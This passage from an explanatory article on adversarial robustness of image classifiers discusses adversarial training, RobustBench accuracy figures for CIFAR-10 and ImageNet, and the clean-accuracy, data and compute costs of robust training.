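Even if they were, the bound would allow 76% accuracy, not zero. Such results may limit how robust a classifier can become on some data, but they don't explain why the accuracy of naturally trained networks falls to near zero at the usual radii.

### Adversarial training as a test

If the images or the architecture made failure unavoidable, changing only the training objective would not help. Adversarial training does exactly that. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

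minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes training a classifier on attacked CIFAR-10 images. For each batch, the training procedure takes seven PGD steps of 2/255 to approximate the highest loss within a radius of 8/255 around each image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Updating the weights against a fixed perturbation may not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, one can hold the worst perturbation fixed while computing the gradient for the weights if the loss is smooth. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

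With ordinary training, the wide network classifies 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. With adversarial training on the same photographs, the same architecture reaches 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the attack.

The result also holds under stronger attacks, and later models do considerably better. These entries from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table show the progress at 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

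| Network | Year | Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, naturally trained | – | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

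The last of these ranks first. Adding a filtering step called MeanSparse to the same model gives 75.28% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filter reduces that to 73.10%. Bunzel, who used the leaderboard in July 2026, notes that its newest model dates from 2024. The record has therefore stood for about two years.

Near-zero accuracy at 8/255 thus depends on the training objective and is not forced by the CIFAR-10 images or the architecture. The same seems to hold for ImageNet, where the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% accuracy on unmodified images and 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255. That model also uses MeanSparse, so the 62.12% may be a little high.

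Architecture still has some effect. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned to classify images with ordinary training. A boundary that is some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of this vulnerability to the last layer. Replacing that layer with a rule that picks the nearest class centre made a naturally trained ResNet-34 much more accurate under Auto-PGD at small perturbation radii. This is weak evidence of robustness without results from gradient-free attacks on the same network.

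### What robustness costs

To measure how much a defense lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, Bunzel compared each defended model on RobustBench with a naturally trained model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Defended models | Average change in ordinary accuracy | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
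| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

On CIFAR-10, the average model defended against l∞ attacks misclassifies about two and a half times as many ordinary images as its undefended counterpart. This makes the defense a poor choice for an application that nobody is likely to attack.

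These averages include many older models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 entry is 1.1 points below the naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard. But that comparison understates the loss, because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The gap is 5.8 points against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Bunzel lists, which reaches 99.50%.

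Some of the loss in accuracy may be permanent. If the most predictive patterns are fragile, as in the two-coordinate example, a robust classifier cannot use them. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and ordinary training does not find it. Extra images raised both kinds of accuracy, which suggests that much of the current loss comes from limited data.

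Robust training requires a lot of data. The leading model used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. Increasing the number of synthetic images from 50 million to 300 million, along with using a larger network, raised accuracy under attack by about three percentage points.

Adversarial training also takes more compute. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to each weight update, so going through the data once takes about eight times as much compute as in ordinary training. Faster methods can get close to the early results. RobustBench lists two smaller networks from work on fast adversarial training with 43.21% and 43.93% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. The leaderboard doesn't record training compute, but its highest entries combine adversarial training with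 much larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images, which also take compute to produce.
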